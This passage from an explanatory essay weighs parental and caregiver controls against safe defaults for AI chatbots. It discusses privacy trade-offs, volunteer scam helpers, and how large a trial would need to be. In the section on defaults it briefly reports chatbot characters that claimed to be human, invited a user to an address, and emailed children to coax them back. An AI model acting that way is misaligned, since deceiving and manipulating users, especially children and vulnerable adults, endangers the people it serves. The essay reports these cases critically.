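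None of these projects measured harm, and a larger University of Washington trial won't either. The trial, planned for 240 people, tests a tool that helps families facing memory loss talk about care technology (DecenTrialz, *The "Let's Talk Tech" Tool to Support Decision Making About Technology Use*, 2025). It compares the tool with usual care on how prepared people feel to make decisions, according to TrialX's page of the same name.

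### Where the requirements conflict

Full logs help a parent notice problems earlier, but they reduce the child's privacy and give the child a reason to write somewhere else. Time-limited access eases this conflict because the parent sees little until there is a specific reason to see more. That reason is usually an alert, so the arrangement depends on how well the classifier works. The parents and experts whom Yu and colleagues interviewed disagreed about where to set the alert threshold, and no setting will satisfy both.

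Detailed controls are also harder to use. Driscoll and colleagues recommend letting parents adjust how the chatbot handles each kind of situation. A parent who chose among five kinds of reply for each of the researchers' 12 scenarios would face a page of 60 boxes, and many families never open the settings page. A company could instead offer a preset for each age band and ask parents to decide only when the night cut-off starts, who gets alerts, and whether there is a weekly summary. A preset won't fit any family exactly, but a parent can set it up in a few minutes.

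Presets also make it easier to loosen restrictions as a child grows up. The app could move to the next age band on the child's birthday, after notifying both parent and child a month before. A parent could keep a restriction by giving a reason the child can read. For someone losing their memory, the settings need to tighten over time, and the person can decide in advance when they should. While she is well, the widow could tell the app, "If I pay for the same thing twice in a week, tell my niece."

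### People without an engaged caregiver

These controls depend on somebody being there to use them. Of the 21 parents in Driscoll and colleagues' study whose child had used a chatbot, 10 had neither monitored nor adjusted that use, although all had been willing to spend 45 minutes discussing the subject. Other children have caregivers who are ill, absent or dangerous. Older people can also lack support. A participant in *'SSL?! What on earth is that?'* (2024), a study of safe browsing on phones, had no friends or family to ask for help. *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer* (2026) notes that even older people with family may refuse help with fraud or hide what is happening, and that relatives often step in late.

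Volunteers could fill part of the gap. For *Social Support for Mobile Security* (2023), Mendel and Toch built Meerkat, an app that sends a screenshot of a suspicious message to a helper. Over five days, 65 adults aged 20 to 45 used it, some asking about made-up scam texts and others answering. The app randomly sent each request to either a friend or relative or an anonymous volunteer. People were 8% more willing to follow advice from someone close and felt less exposed asking them, but most said they would follow the volunteers' advice too. Participants in the safe-browsing study worried that strangers offering help might be unreliable or manipulative. Scammers would certainly sign up, so a charity or library would have to vet the helpers.

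A phone can give some help without a helper. In another part of the AppMoD research, the phone showed what share of earlier advisers had chosen each response. Older people who then decided alone were right 76.8% of the time, more often than people in the earlier test who had asked a relative. This would work for a scam text that thousands of people receive, but it can't work for a conversation that a chatbot or a criminal makes up for one person.

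### The case for safe defaults

The strongest argument for safe defaults is that they reach everyone. Suppose a set of parental controls prevents 30% of serious harms in the families that use them, and one family in ten uses them. The controls then prevent 3% of serious harms among all children. A default that prevents 5% and applies to every child would prevent more. The controls would prevent more than the default only if more than one family in six used them, and the families who don't are probably the ones whose children need protection most.

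Much of what a chatbot should do by default is already clear. The child-safety experts in *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) wanted it to say that it is AI, put the most important source of help at the top of a list, and offer advice for different ages without asking how old the child is. One suggested that it remind children that it doesn't know everything about them. Other defaults follow from cases already described. A chatbot shouldn't claim to be human when someone sincerely asks, or invite anyone to an address. Either rule might have saved Thongbue Wongbandue, whose family didn't know the character existed. Characters also shouldn't email children to coax them back, as some did to families in the Character.AI study.

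Defaults have their own weaknesses. They depend on the company's estimate of a user's age, so a 13-year-old registered as 19 gets the adult version. If they are too blunt, a 15-year-old may find the safe chatbot cold and switch to a less safe one. A default labeled safe may also change little, as ChatGPT's teen mode did on several measures that Common Sense Media tested.

Default settings probably still affect total harm more than any control a caregiver operates. But the caregiver may matter more for a particular person, since no default would have found the widow a lift to bridge.

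### The trial that is missing

Researchers could test which controls work by randomly assigning families to different sets. All families would get the same safe defaults and alerts, because it would be hard to justify withholding a crisis alert from some of them. Half would also get a night cut-off. Half of the families with the cut-off, and half of those without it, would get a shared weekly summary with prompts for talking. After six months, researchers who didn't know which controls a family had would compare the young people's problematic use and distress, and whether those in crisis got help from an adult.

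The number of families a trial needs depends on the smallest effect it is meant to detect. For two groups, the usual formula is n = 16/d² families per group, where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up from 15.7. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d. Detecting an effect of 0.2 takes 16/0.04 = 400 families per group, and detecting an effect of 0.1 takes 16/0.01 = 1,600.

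The larger number is the better one to plan for, because giving up AI assistants altogether for two weeks reduced adults' loneliness by only 0.10 standard deviations in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, and a night cut-off is a much milder change. Because the design gives each control to half of the families, 3,200 families in total could test both the cut-off and the summary, as long as neither changes the other's effect. But if half the families given a control switched it off, an effect of 0.1 would shrink to 0.05, and the trial would need 6,400 families per group.

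Measuring an improvement in crisis help takes far more people because crises are rare. Suppose half of teenagers in crisis now get help from an adult within a day, and a clearer alert would raise this to 60%. That is also an effect of about 0.2, so the trial needs 400 crises in each group. At the earlier example's rate of one teenager in a thousand each week, the trial would need about 15,000 teenagers per group to reach that number in six months. This part of the trial would have to vary what the alert says, since everyone would get one.

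A university could just about afford the smaller version. Paying 3,200 families $40 a week, the rate Zhao and colleagues paid, would cost $3.3 million over six months. But a university can't add a weekly summary to ChatGPT or rewrite its alerts, and it would struggle to recruit 30,000 teenagers. A company can change the settings on a random selection of accounts in an afternoon. It also has reasons not to publish a disappointing result, and Meta never published Project MYST.

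A regulator could require the trial, make the company register the outcomes it will measure beforehand, and have outside researchers analyse the data and publish whatever they find. Those researchers should also question the young people, because the company's records can't show whether a girl who stopped chatting at 10 p.m. went to sleep or opened another app.
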